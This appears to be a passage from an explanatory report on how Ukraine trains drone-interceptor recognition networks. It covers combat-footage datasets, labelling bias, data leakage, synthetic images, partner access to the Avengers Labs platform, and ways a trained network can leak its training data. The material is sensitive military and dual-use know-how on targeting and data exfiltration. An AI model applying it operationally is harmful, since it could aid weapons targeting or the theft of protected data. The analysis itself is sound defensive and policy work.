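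Public evidence on Fiducial's performance comes almost entirely from the company and its partners. Verbruggen said that in some test runs the pilot had to take over to prevent a collision. Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch drone target acquisition system tested in Ukraine* reports Brave1's statement that the system, fitted to the Ukrainian Wovkulaka Spitfire interceptor, was highly efficient at detecting, tracking and intercepting targets. Neither statement gives the number of attempts, the hit rate or the speed of the targets. In November 2025 the company aimed to equip more than 20,000 interceptors a month from early 2026. At the end of April 2026, Roos described the company as still working to turn pilot contracts into larger orders.

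## Where does the training footage come from, and how is it prepared?

The most useful training images for an interceptor come from combat, where crews film Shaheds whenever they chase them. This gives developers plenty of raw video, but someone has to select, label and divide it before a network can learn from it. Mistakes at this stage can produce a network that does well in tests but badly in the air.

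### From the camera to the network and back

Training footage comes from cameras on interceptors and on the ground. An interceptor's camera films the target from the air at close range, but often for only a few seconds. A ground camera can film for longer and more steadily, but it shows the drone from below, which is not the view an interceptor gets. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the visual data Ukraine has accumulated since 2022 comes from "mostly analog, cheap cameras".

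*9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (Euromaidan Press, March 2026) reported that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day. Crews' recordings are brought together by uploading them, but much of the footage stays scattered among units and databases. Ukraine's main central store is DELTA, the military's battle-management system, which gathers reports and drone video from the front. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, also collects video. Its founder told The Japan Times (2024) that by December 2024 it had 2 million hours from more than 15,000 drone crews. Analysts interviewed by Euromaidan Press think Russia lags behind Ukraine in organising such data.

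*Selection* means finding the stretches of video that show a target and discarding most of their nearly identical frames. Thermal video can be even more repetitive. Lenhard and colleagues note that export-restricted thermal cameras often deliver fewer than nine images a second, and that a recorder running at 25 frames a second fills the gaps with copies. At least 16 of every 25 frames would then be exact duplicates.

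In *annotation*, a person draws a box around the target in each remaining frame and labels it. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning the data are, along with training, the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. An older network can speed this up by drawing the first boxes for a person to correct. But the person may overlook drones that the older network missed, and training then teaches the new network to ignore them, because a drone without a box counts as background.

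The developer then splits the frames into three sets. The network learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose a confidence threshold, and keeps the test set for a final check.

After training and validation, the developer loads the new weights onto the interceptor's computer. The next flights produce new footage, and the recordings in which the network failed are the most useful for the next round of training, if crews upload them.

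### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine has two state platforms for training military neural networks. They are easy to confuse because the defence ministry promotes both and both hold images of Shahed drones.

The *Brave1 Dataroom* opened in January 2026 and was designed with interceptors in mind. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it runs on software from the US company Palantir and holds visual and thermal images that service members collected of aerial targets, including Shaheds. Developers can train, test and validate their networks there. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported that only Ukrainian companies had access at first. The article describes these companies training their algorithms on the platform, although its headline suggests that the data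 trains Palantir's own AI.

By June 2026 more than 100 companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom's images cover different weather conditions, times of day and sensors. This variety probably helps more than a large number of similar images would, because networks do badly on images from an unfamiliar camera. The ministry also claims that real combat data "significantly improves" recognition accuracy, but it gives no scores from before and after. Some of the companies with access may not have a working network.

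*Avengers Labs* comes from the Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, the team behind DELTA, and covers much more than air defence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a dataset of 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, that the team keeps expanding. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shaheds and reconnaissance drones.

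| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Brave1 and state partners, with Palantir software | The team behind DELTA |
| Content | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets | Ground targets, infantry and aerial targets |
| Announced size | None given | 5 million annotated frames |
| Main source | Recordings by service members | DELTA |
| Users | Ukrainian companies | Ukrainian companies and partner countries |

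Five million frames would last only 56 hours if played at 25 frames a second, while OCHI alone had 2 million hours of video in 2024. But labelling those frames at ten seconds each would take one person nearly 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The shortage is therefore in labelled footage, as Walrus suggests.

The total is also a poor guide to what an interceptor developer can use, because the ministry has not said what share of the frames show aerial targets, or how many of those were filmed from a pursuing aircraft. A network for finding Shaheds needs different examples from one for finding tanks. Training needs differ even within air defence. A second National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, and that night thermal and daylight video require separate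 training and evaluation.

### SkyFall's interception videos

Varenikova reported in The New York Times in June 2026 that SkyFall trained its recognition system on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. Brave1 told her that dozens of companies were using the same videos. SkyFall therefore probably relied less on private data than readers might infer from that figure, and its rivals can train on much the same videos.

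The company also flies regularly against replica Shaheds, but it could not launch enough to train the system fully. At the demonstration Varenikova attended, five men launched one lightweight replica from a forest clearing. A team flying ten replicas a day would need almost three years to match the number of combat videos.

Replicas probably have other weaknesses as training targets. A light model without a Shahed's engine has the right outline but the wrong heat signature, and it may fly much more slowly. If most launches are at a few test sites, the same trees and fields keep appearing behind the target. But a developer can choose the distance, angle and light when filming a replica, so a company could use replicas to fill a known gap in its combat footage, such as a head-on approach at dusk.

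The number of videos is a better measure of this collection than the number of frames. If each video showed the target for ten seconds at 25 frames a second, 10,000 videos would contain 2.5 million frames but only 10,000 encounters, or fewer if several videos came from the same chase. SkyFall counts only dozens of AI-assisted strikes, so pilots must have flown nearly all these interceptions by hand. The network was therefore trained mostly on approaches that pilots chose and completed.

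### Combat video as a commercial product

A company can also buy labelled footage. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, has added a collection from Ukraine to its library. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, says the video is labelled and validated, and is available now to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. In 2025 the company won a US contract worth up to $708 million over seven years to label data for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images.

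Half a million hours of footage is too much for people to have labelled frame by frame. Even one frame per second would make 1.8 billion frames, 360 times the size of the Avengers dataset, and labelling them at ten seconds each would take 5 million hours. Either software did most of the labelling, or the company labelled only selected parts. A buyer would need to know which, because software can repeat the same mistake throughout the collection.

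It is also unclear how much of the footage would help an interceptor. Kant lists "aerial object detection", vehicle classification and ground activity among the labels, but "aerial object detection" could mean finding objects in the air or finding them on the ground from the air. He did not disclose where the footage came from, so a buyer cannot easily check whether it overlaps with other collections.

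Kant says the footage includes every weather condition and every type of terrain. This is a seller's claim and unlikely to be literally true, because small drones cannot fly in the worst weather and their footage will include little of it.

### What combat footage leaves out

Crews record video for combat, so a collection made from it reflects where they flew and what they kept. Interception videos are biased because they exist only for encounters in which a crew found the target. If the pilot searched a hazy sky and saw nothing, an annotator may not find the Shahed in the video either. The hardest images are then missing from the collection or have no bounding box marking the drone.

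Keeping only the videos of successful missions can make a network's test score misleadingly high. In an invented example, crews fly 600 missions in clear air and 400 in haze, and succeed in 80% of the clear missions and 20% of the hazy ones. The successes give 480 clear videos and 80 hazy ones, so haze accounts for 40% of the missions but only 14% of the videos. A network that finds the target in 90% of clear missions and 40% of hazy ones would score 83% on a test drawn from these videos, but it would find the target in only 70% of all 1,000 missions.

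Crews also have little reason to film birds and friendly aircraft. The ministry's descriptions of the two platforms mention Shaheds and reconnaissance drones, but not birds or Ukrainian aircraft. If no training image contains a bird, labelling a bird as a Shahed never raises the training error, so training does nothing to prevent that mistake. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are images of other objects that resemble the target.

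In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) added 19,875 colour photographs and 100 thermal images of birds to the drone images they used to train their networks. This improved drone detection in some versions of one of the three network designs, but the gain in the best version was small. They scored the networks on 3,000 thermal images of multicopters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a network would mistake a bird for a drone. Adding images of friendly aircraft would be harder, because Ukraine would have to record its own interceptors and aeroplanes from the angles at which another interceptor might meet them.

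*Labelling errors* distort both the training and the test. Lenhard and colleagues found drones without boxes in public thermal collections, and boxes that hardly touched the drone. They also found that some annotators drew the box tightly around the drone's body, while others included its arms and propeller blur. If the body measures 18 by 18 pixels and the whole drone 24 by 24, a network that has learned to draw the tight box perfectly gets an IoU of only 0.56 against the looser one. That score is just above the usual threshold of 0.50, and a further error of one or two pixels could push it below.

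*Text and symbols on the screen* can also distort a network's training. Lenhard and colleagues found timestamps, compass headings and crosshairs burned into recordings. Pilots' video probably often has them too, and in a successful interception the Shahed tends to be near the crosshair. A network could learn to locate the drone by the crosshair instead of by the drone's shape. It would then perform worse on an interceptor whose software receives the camera's picture before the crosshair is added.

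Developers disagree about how far quantity can make up for these faults. Walrus says that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the network. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, credits his system's performance to consistent training and a lot of data, and says it has learned from "millions" of videos. In the thermal tests, changing the training data affected the scores much more than changing the network did. This supports Walrus on this point, but the tests do not rule out a benefit from more data. However, more videos of successful interceptions would leave the share of hazy missions in the example at 14%, so a developer would need different videos to correct that bias.

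### Splitting by frame or by flight

Even if every label is right, splitting video frames at random inflates the test score. Suppose a company has video from 100 flights, with 300 frames from each, and puts a random 20% of the 30,000 frames in the test set. Almost every test frame has a frame just before it and another just after, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For the other 96% of test frames, the network has trained on a frame filmed a fraction of a second earlier or later.

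Researchers call this fault data leakage. If the network detects 95% of drones in near-copies of its training images but 60% in flights left out of its training data, the random split gives a score of about 95%. The company can avoid this by putting 80 whole flights in the training set and 20 in the test set. The score then drops to about 60%, which is much closer to what a crew can expect on its next flight.

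Splitting by flight also makes plain how small the test is. It has 6,000 frames but only 20 flights, and frames from one flight tend to succeed or fail together. If each flight counts as a single trial, the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty caused by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. A rival network that scored 65% on the same test would not clearly be better.

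Some developers do let similar images end up in both the training and test sets, a form of data leakage. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with people who build vision systems for cars. One had mixed the images from all the vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another traced the leakage to repeatedly splitting the data, which left no valid test set. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) examined a video collection from which earlier researchers had typically taken random frames or every tenth frame for training. In a plot of the main differences between images, the training and test frames largely overlapped. This overlap was absent when the split kept the two sets apart.

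*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) concludes that a network usually memorises which objects appear with which backgrounds if frames from one recorded sequence are in both the training and test sets. An interceptor's network could therefore learn to recognise a particular bank of cloud instead of the Shahed in front of it.

Splitting one collection into training and test sets by flight may not be enough when many companies share the same footage. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found leakage both within and between collections, and showed that networks memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies. A company that trains on the shared interception videos and tests on purchased footage could unknowingly have the same flights in both. Testing only on flights recorded after the last training video would mostly solve this problem. It would also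 be more realistic, because crews always use a network on flights that take place after it has been trained.

### When the Shahed changes

Training on past flights works best if future targets look the same, but Russia keeps changing its drones. Euromaidan Press' *How to annihilate 500 drones in one night when gunpowder runs low* cites a report in The Economist that Russia had modified the Shahed six times by mid-2025. One new version carried a camera and a machine-vision module. The Kyiv Independent also reported that some Shaheds had begun to manoeuvre and carry systems for avoiding interceptors. Each change can cause domain shift, but the remedy depends on what has changed.

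A change to an aircraft's shape alters the outline that the network has learned to recognise. Manoeuvring can have a similar effect. A Shahed in level flight looks like a thin line from behind, but its triangular wing becomes visible when it banks. If nearly all the training videos show level flight, the training set contains few examples of the banked view. New annotated frames can correct this once crews have filmed enough of them.

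A change in *heat signature* matters mainly to thermal cameras. A jet engine with a hot exhaust produces a different pattern from a piston engine driving a propeller. The hotter jet may be easier to detect, but a network trained on propeller-driven Shaheds could still misclassify it. Training on new thermal frames should help here too.

A change of *speed* adds some blur but otherwise hardly alters the drone's appearance in a single frame. It does affect the software that links one frame to the next. On the example camera with a 60-degree view, a Shahed crossing 100 metres away at 200 km/h moves about 21 pixels between frames at 30 frames a second. At 400 km/h it moves about 41. Software that rejects movements of more than 30 pixels as false detections would discard the faster drone even if the network had recognised it. A developer can raise that limit without new training images.

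Software cannot help an interceptor that is too slow to reach its target. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reported in October that air defences were struggling to keep up with jet-powered drones. Better recognition could save some search time, but the interceptor must still be fast enough to catch the drone or be positioned ahead of it.

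Domain shift also occurs when the enemy changes nothing. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reviews thermal collections filmed from drones and finds that they differ widely in weather, time of day, altitude and sensor. Its targets are ground vehicles, but the camera conditions are similar. Lenhard and colleagues suggest that good records of how a camera processes its images would let developers choose training images with the same faults as the camera they plan to use. The variety of sensors in the Brave1 Dataroom could help if each image comes with such a record.

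### What synthetic images can repair

The training data lacks footage of a new version of the Shahed until crews have filmed it. Developers can try to make up for this with synthetic images, which a computer generates together with the correct boxes. Liiv and colleagues, who work at the Estonian company Marduk Technologies and the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested how well this works with thermal images of small drones.

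The researchers began with 2,000 landscape photographs from the web and kept 1,751. One AI model described each photograph in words, and another used the descriptions to generate backgrounds that resembled thermal images. The researchers discarded the faulty backgrounds, leaving 1,362. They placed three-dimensional models of quadcopters in front of these, varied the position, angle, fog and camera settings, and added noise and blur to some of the images. This produced 20,000 images containing 29,945 drones, all annotated automatically.

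Networks trained only on these synthetic images did poorly on real thermal video. Adding 100 real images improved detection substantially. The synthetic images were useful alongside real ones, but the researchers conclude that they cannot replace real images from the right kind of camera. The synthetic backgrounds looked plausible but did not reproduce how heat spreads through a scene or how a thermal sensor records it.

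In the synthetic images, the researchers made the drone glow more brightly against dark backgrounds so that it stayed visible. This was a reasonable way to get usable examples, but it left out many cases in which a drone is about as warm as its background. More images made this way would do little to reduce the many misses that Lenhard and colleagues found among such drones.

The success with 100 real images is encouraging for interceptor developers because a few nights of combat could supply that many. The images would need to come from as many flights as possible, since 100 frames from one chase show only one encounter. The experiment used quadcopters seen from the ground, so learning to recognize a fast, fixed-wing target filmed from another aircraft might take more images.

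Synthetic images are probably most useful in the first days after a new version of the Shahed appears. Ukrainian engineers already study Shahed wreckage, which is plentiful. The deputy director of a farming company told Moroziuk (2026), in *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up*, that her staff had found as many as five drones in the fields last year. A developer could use such wreckage to build a three-dimensional model of the new version and generate images of it from many angles. The developer could begin training the network on these images to recognize the drone's rough shape, but would have to estimate its heat signature until the first real thermal recordings arrived.

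## How do partner countries train on the data without receiving it?

A British or Danish company that wants to build an interceptor cannot film Shahed attacks at home. Ukraine has the footage but does not want copies of it abroad, so it has opened a secure training platform, Avengers Labs, to other countries. The company sends its neural network into a computing environment that Ukraine controls, trains it there on images the company cannot take away, and leaves with the trained network.

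### From application to trained network

The legal basis is Resolution No. 310, which Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers adopted on 12 March 2026 as an experimental project. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a guide by the law firm Asters, a company can apply by writing to the defence ministry if it already belongs to one of several recognised groups, such as contractors under state defence contracts. Foreign defence authorities can get access through a treaty or an access agreement with Ukraine. Foreign companies have so far gained access through their governments. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry asks companies to propose how they would use the platform.

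The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reviews a company's application within 30 days. It requires that no owner, beneficial owner or manager has ties to Russia and that the company owns no business there. The company must also be free of Ukrainian and international sanctions and stay out of the occupied territories. The rules exclude Russia, states with serious gaps in their controls on money laundering or terrorist financing, states under EU restrictions on arms transfers, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. These criteria cover ownership and money but do little to assess how an applicant will use a trained network, although the EU imposes some of its arms embargoes because of how a government treats people.

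A successful applicant signs a licence agreement, which must set the territory and duration of use and cover confidentiality, monitoring, liability for breaches and the possible use of subcontractors. The licence is non-exclusive, so competitors can train on the same images. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for it, while agreements with foreign users can include a charge. In practice, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report from November, foreign companies get the data free but must license whatever they build with it to Ukraine's military.

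To train a network, the company picks a type of target from a menu, such as tanks in winter or Russian drones in thermal video. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, which summarises the same report, describes training runs on thousands or tens of thousands of images of one target type. The runs take place in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment, and the company's staff do not watch the videos. They judge the network by its false alarms and missed targets, then install it on an aerial drone, a ground robot or a boat. Both outlets put the archive at more than 5 million videos, but the ministry, which built it, counts 5 million annotated frames. The ministry's figure, which means far less material, is more likely to be right.

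Developers find it harder to train a good network when they can't see the images. They normally look at the frames where a network failed to spot problems such as a missing box or a crosshair burned into the picture. They also need to know which frames come from the same flight so they can split the data properly. On a closed platform, the operator has to split the data for them, and a random split would inflate every company's score in a way the company could not easily check. A small sample of cleared images, together with the target size and weather for each miss, would give developers much of what they need without opening the archive.

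### Who owns the network, and who else may have it

Asters' list of items that every access agreement must cover does not include ownership of the trained network. The resolution classifies AI models developed in the project as military-purpose goods, which determines how Ukraine regulates them but not who owns them. The best clue is the licence condition, because a company can license software to Ukraine's military only if it holds the rights to it. So the companies probably own their networks and Ukraine gets the right to use them. If that right doesn't include later versions, it could lose much of its value the next time Russia changes the Shahed.

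*Export* requires a permit. Under Resolution No. 310, the defence ministry may export the project's goods with authorisation from the State Export Control Service. A second resolution, No. 875, took effect on 8 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) describes it as a simplified procedure for transferring military goods, dual-use goods and related technologies abroad during martial law. Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* lists a review period of 30 calendar days, a permit fee of 20–30% and a principle of "tacit consent", which normally means that an authority's silence counts as approval.

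It is unclear which procedure applies to a network that a foreign company has trained on the platform. Tacit consent would be a weak safeguard, because an official cannot tell what the network contains by reading the file. The platform's servers are also outside Ukraine, according to Slovo i Dilo, so the network may never cross the Ukrainian border.

Ukraine has the least control over *onward transfer*, the passing of a trained network to a third country. The resolution forbids direct access that would let anyone extract, copy or pass on the content of the ministry's databases. A trained network is not a copy of that content, so restrictions on its transfer have to come from the licence and from export law. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* provides for sharing the British partnership's outputs with trusted allies "by mutual agreement". This gives Ukraine only a political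 veto, because the declaration creates no legal obligations. A licence that names the permitted countries could make this veto legally binding.

### The agreements so far

Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko announced the project on the day the cabinet adopted the resolution. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026), she says that there is high demand for the data among companies and that Ukrainian forces will get better means of detecting and striking the enemy. No foreign government had joined the platform at that stage. Germany and Ukraine announced an arrangement of their own in April.

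President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed the British declaration in Kyiv on 24 August. It covers government work on jointly developed models and secure computing, company work on agreed military problems, and university research. The leaders wanted to start with pilot projects and promised further arrangements within a few months. Three days later, a defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

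On 25 September, the British defence ministry announced its partnership with Avengers Labs and invited up to 12 companies to submit proposals. It particularly wants technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, also gives 12 as the upper limit. According to some of the November reports, 12 British companies will get access, but that number probably comes from the September limit rather than a count of companies already at work.

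Denmark followed in November, when it signed a letter of intent with Ukraine on AI and data for defence (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). Danish companies are unlikely to have done much training on the platform by December, because a letter of intent is only a plan and Britain took a month to get from its declaration to a call for proposals.

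Whether Britain was the first partner, four months after the German arrangement, depends on what it was first to do. Livingstone writes that Ukraine had already shared combat data for AI training with allies, but had never given a foreign country access to the training platform itself. DroneXL (2026) similarly calls London the first to sign "for the full archive", and The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) limits the claim to Avengers Labs. Livingstone does not name the earlier recipients, but an arrangement with Germany about data or future cooperation would fit her distinction.

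The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, made a broader claim of "world-first access to real battlefield data", which is wrong if Livingstone's account is right. Streeting also overlooked the half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage that NATO users could already train on in June, according to *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026).

### What each side gains

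Partners gain labelled images they could not collect in peacetime, and updates that let them retrain when the target changes. But the ministry releases the data only after a delay. A few weeks would hardly matter for tanks, whose appearance changes slowly, but would leave partners without real images of a new version of the Shahed when they most need them for training.

Ukraine's gains are harder to count. In the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, called the exchange a "win-win partnership" that would bring Ukraine faster progress on autonomous systems. The most concrete gain is the software licences. If twelve companies each build a usable network, Ukraine's military may use all twelve without having paid for the work. But a British company will design for its own customer's aircraft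 and cameras, and Ukrainian engineers may have to adapt the result before it works on a $1,000 interceptor.

Britain also offers its universities, researchers and technology companies. DroneXL counts a missile deal as part of what Britain gives in return. London has allowed the manufacturer MBDA to release classified information on British components of the SCALP long-range missile so that Ukraine can set up assembly lines. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* mentions the missile decision next to the AI deal but doesn't make either a condition of the other. Ukraine probably gains politically as well, since a government whose arms industry trains on Ukrainian data has one more reason to keep supporting Ukraine.

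Few results are public. On the day of the declaration, the British government announced pilot projects with three start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that guards military bases, and another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. Neither tests whether Avengers footage improves a network that recognises drones. Slovo i Dilo also mentions two AI models that Ukraine and NATO developed by October, one to predict Russian drone attacks and one to help plan artillery operations, but it does not link them to Avengers Labs.

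The only performance figure comes from a company that already uses a network from the platform in combat. Its head says that fewer than 5% of signals were false during training, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. This is weak evidence because the figure may describe images the network had already learned, and it comes without a rate of missed targets. It is also unclear what the 5% measures. It would be a good result if 5% of the boxes the network draws were wrong, but a false alarm in 5% of empty frames would mean three false alarms every two seconds from a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

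### What a trained network can give away

Ukrainian officials say that companies train "without direct access to sensitive databases". The companies' staff have no such access, but their software must read the images to train on them. How well this protects the data therefore depends on how much of it can leave inside the trained network.

A trained network's size limits how much of its training data it can store. The largest network that Lenhard and colleagues tested on thermal images has 43.7 million weights, which take up 175 megabytes at four bytes each. If an average frame takes up 100 kilobytes, an archive of 5 million frames takes up 500 gigabytes, nearly 3,000 times as much. A network of this kind cannot store the whole archive, but it could hold traces of some images.

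Such traces come from memorisation, which can also inflate a network's test score. Video makes memorisation more likely because the network trains on many near-copies of each scene. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable training images from some networks, mainly those that generate pictures or were trained on few examples. A detector outputs only boxes, labels and scores, which makes reconstruction harder.

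Membership inference is a more limited attack that reveals whether a particular image was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) showed that an outsider can often work this out from a network's outputs alone, because networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on. The attack is less reliable when few of the tested images come from the training set. Suppose a network gives a score above 0.95 to 70% of its training images and 40% of other images. If an attacker tests 10,000 images, 100 of which were in the training set, 70 training images and 3,960 others will score above 0.95, so fewer than 2% of the high-scoring images were used in training.

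For Shahed footage this attack is a minor worry, because the attacker must already have the image. It could matter more if the images showed a secret site and the attacker wanted to know whether Ukraine had filmed it.

Deliberately hiding training data in a network is a more serious threat than accidental memorisation. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) studied a case much like a training platform, where an outsider supplies the training program, the owner of the data runs it in isolation, and the outsider later gets the network. They found that such a program could hide training data in the weights with little loss of accuracy. A program that used a quarter of the space in the 175-megabyte network could hide about 440 frames, or more than 5 million map coordinates, one for every frame in the archive.

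Coordinates would be far more useful to Russia than pictures of its own drones, so removing the place and time from each file before training protects Ukraine more than hiding the pictures from the company's staff. According to Livingstone, the ministry does anonymise the data. If that includes removing the coordinates, the files can no longer leak them directly. Analysts could still locate some frames by matching a treeline or road junction with satellite images, but not frames that show only a Shahed against the sky.

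The enemy may also capture the network itself. Anyone who recovers it from a wrecked drone can test what it recognises and what it misses, even if access to the footage is restricted. Interceptors are less likely to be captured than strike drones because they mostly fly over their own side's territory.

### What controls on the output can do

The platform's operator can make smuggling data out in a model's weights much harder by examining the company's training program, or by allowing only standard programs that the operator supplies. The second option is safer, but it prevents the company from using its own training method, which may be its main strength. The operator can also accept only files of a fixed format and size, and round the weights to fewer digits before release, which destroys information hidden in the last digits. Rounding has little downside because developers often do it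 anyway for speed, but it does not stop a program that hides data more robustly.

Differential privacy reduces memorisation by limiting how much any single image can change the weights and adding random noise during training. It offers a mathematical guarantee, which the other controls lack. It also lowers accuracy, and the loss tends to be greatest for rare examples, such as a new version of the Shahed that crews have filmed only a handful of times, because the method limits the influence of those few images. Applying the limit to single frames protects less than it appears to, since one flight can supply hundreds of them, so the limit would have to apply to whole flights.

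The operator can try known attacks on a finished network before releasing it. If they fail, the network is probably safe from those attacks, but it may still contain images. Once the network is released, the platform's controls no longer have any effect on it. The owner of a commercial AI service can avoid this problem by keeping the network on its own servers and sending customers only the answers. This doesn't work for an interceptor that has to find its target under jamming, because it must carry the network on board.

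It is therefore plausible that sensitive data is protected from bulk copying. A dishonest company could still take data out through its own training program, and how well Ukraine guards against that depends on checks it has not described publicly. Leaked frames of Shaheds in flight would do little damage either way, but frames that show Ukrainian positions or equipment would need stricter checks.

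### Federated learning and plain copies

Federated learning is another way to train on data without collecting it in one place. Each owner trains the same network on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a coordinator, who averages them:

shared weight = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + … + n_K × w_K) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here w₁ is the weight that the first owner's training produced, n₁ is the number of images it used, and K is the number of owners. If Ukraine trained on 90,000 images and Denmark on 10,000, Ukraine's weights would count for nine tenths of the average. The owners then repeat the process many times, starting each round from the shared network.

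Federated learning suits a group of owners who each have a useful share of the data, such as hospitals with their own patients. Ukraine has nearly all the Shahed footage, so its partners would have little to contribute. Federated learning would also send out new weights after every round, which would give an attacker more information than one finished network. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed training images from the updates these systems exchange, at least when each update came from only a few images. The method could become useful if partner countries built up their own interception footage and were as unwilling as Ukraine to hand it over.

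The other option is to hand over copies of the data. Enabled Intelligence's collection of Ukrainian footage is closer to this approach. A buyer can look at every frame, correct the labels, split the data by flight and mix in images from its own cameras. This is clearly the best arrangement for the developer but the worst for the owner, who can permanently lose control of the footage through one careless or dishonest recipient.

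| | Secure platform | Federated learning | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the owner | A finished network | Changed weights after every round | The footage |
| What the partner can look at | Scores and counts | Its own images | Every image |
| Access to new footage | While the licence lasts | While the owners take part | Only with a new delivery |
| What the owner can still stop | Further training | Further training | Only new deliveries |

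Of these options, the platform is a sensible choice for Ukraine. Developers could achieve somewhat better quality with direct access to the images, but this way Ukraine keeps the archive and decides who trains on it next.

### Suppliers, people in the footage, and later use

By data sovereignty, officials mean keeping that decision in Ukraine's hands. One objection is that Ukraine has already given some of this control to foreign suppliers. The Brave1 Dataroom, for example, runs on Palantir's software, and a supplier can raise its prices, change its terms or receive orders from its own government. The ministry can answer that its own centre developed Avengers Labs, which makes Ukraine less dependent on Palantir for its larger collection.

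The encrypted platform runs on a cloud service abroad, presumably to keep it safe from missiles and power cuts. Encryption protects the stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to train on them. During training, Ukraine therefore relies on the company that runs the computer and on the laws of the country where it is located. Special processors that keep data encrypted in memory can reduce this risk.

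Fakti.bg reports that Fedorov, who oversaw the development of Avengers Labs, has left the ministry and founded an investment fund for autonomous weapons, and that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, is one of its investors. This connection is a good reason for someone independent to review the next contracts, though it is not evidence of improper influence on earlier ones.

Partners become dependent too. British companies will own their networks under the deal, which the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls "AI sovereignty in practice", but they can retrain those networks on new footage only as long as Kyiv lets them.

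Another objection is that the people in the footage did not consent to its use. The archive includes infantry as well as vehicles, and many of its recordings come from strikes, so it shows people in the last moments of their lives. Nobody asked them for consent, and an army cannot ask enemy soldiers for it. Armies have long kept such recordings to study their own operations, but relatives of the dead could reasonably object to using them to build products for companies in other countries.

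The ministry says it anonymises the data and delays its release to protect Ukrainian personnel who are still fighting. These measures do little for the dignity of the dead, because anonymisation cannot remove a person from an image meant to teach a network what a person looks like. The rule that companies do not watch the videos does more for that dignity, because it keeps employees abroad from viewing deaths as part of their work. The objection matters little for interceptors, since a frame of a Shahed in the sky shows no people. Ukraine could therefore license only the aerial categories to air-defence developers.

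The last objection is that Ukraine cannot control how partners later use the networks they train. According to Slovo i Dilo, the licence agreements contain no separate human-rights provisions. The first British pilot project is meant to protect bases from "protestors" as well as spies, so at least one use outside the war is already planned. Ukrainian officials reply that the governments receiving access are responsible for complying with the Geneva Conventions and other treaties. Tiền Phong's *Ukraine mở kho hơn 5 triệu video chiến trường* links this to the fact that Ukraine grants access through agreements between governments.

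Each state answers for its own forces, as the officials rightly say, but this does not explain why Ukraine should ask only for software in return for its data. Kate Bondar, the think-tank researcher, says the data may be less effective in other conflicts, where armies use different weapons and vehicles. This applies to a network trained on Russian tanks or Shaheds, but much less to one trained on people.

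Ukraine keeps leverage over its partners that it would not have if it sold them copies of the data. It cannot recall a trained network, but networks lose accuracy as their targets change, and a partner excluded from the platform loses the footage it needs to update its network. A human-rights clause in the licence, with exclusion as the penalty, would therefore have some force even after the partner has taken the network.

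## What does the operator decide, and at what moment?

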